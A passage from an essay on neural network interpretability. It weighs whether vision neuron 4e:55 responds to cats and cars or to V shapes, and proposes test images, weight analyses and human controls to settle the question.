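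Some independent evidence suggests that small groups of neurons are useful units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that support the same computation, without choosing the computations beforehand. It found thousands of groups, for tasks including grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. The method found no such group for the remaining prompts. These results favour studying neurons directly for some behaviours, but they don't show whether each neuron in a group has one meaning.

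Cammarata promised a companion paper with the technical details of the language-model experiments, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cited the essay when it referred to the work in November.

### Images that would settle it

The pool table and the flames make it less likely than it seemed in 2020 that the neuron responds to an unrelated mixture of cats and cars. They also contradict the statement that such neurons activate only on cats and cars. The eyes and whiskers in the generated pictures are evidence against the neuron responding to a V shape alone. A combination, in which a V shape activates the neuron and details of cats and cars activate it further, fits everything reported so far. It is also the most flexible of the three interpretations, so it most needs a test it could fail.

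| Test image | V shape alone | Unrelated mixture | V shape plus details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of a plain V | Strong | None | Moderate |
| Persian cat with a round, flat face | None | Strong | Moderate |
| Pointed cat's face with the eyes and whiskers painted over | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Pointed cat's face, left as it is | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Two furry cat legs, straight and parallel | None | Strong | Weak |

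"Moderate" needs a numerical range, for instance 30% to 70% of the activation on an ordinary pointed cat's face, because otherwise almost any result would fit the last column. Legs need a separate test because they were part of the 2020 description, so the V-shape interpretation has to explain them too. A pair of legs can form a V, so the V-shape interpretation predicts that legs at an angle to each other will activate the neuron much more than parallel legs.

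Another possible interpretation is that the neuron detects objects turned at an angle to the viewer, like the other pose neurons Cammarata describes. A flat drawing of a V has no such pose, so it could help test this interpretation. A researcher could also rotate a computer model of a car in small steps from a side view to a view of a front corner. If the pose interpretation is right, the neuron's response should depend on the angle even for a car with a rounded front, and another pose neuron should start responding as this one's response weakens.

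The people who chose a pool table and a bullet train were presumably thinking of V shapes. Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* describes the same danger in animal experiments, where researchers who rely on their visual intuitions may miss the patterns that a neuron responds to most. It would help to sort several hundred photographs from across 4e:55's full range of activations, as *Curve Detectors* did to look for a second function, and to have people who can't see the activations mark which photographs contain a V, a cat or a car.

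The neuron's input weights offer evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of images. If 4e:55 gets most of its input from components that detect slanting edges, the V shape is a good description of what it computes. If it gets strong input from detectors of cat eyes and fur and from detectors of headlights and bumpers, but little from edge detectors, then Olah and colleagues' original interpretation was right.

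The last control would measure how easily people find a shared shape where there is none. A researcher could pick two neurons at random, mix half of the images that most strongly activate one with half of those that most strongly activate the other, and ask people what single thing the mixture shows. Finding a V in the cat and car images would be good evidence that the V is there if people confidently named a shape for only 5 out of 100 such mixtures, but weak evidence if they did so for 60. The same control would work for the audits, with an AI tool in place of the people and mixed lists of text in place of the images.
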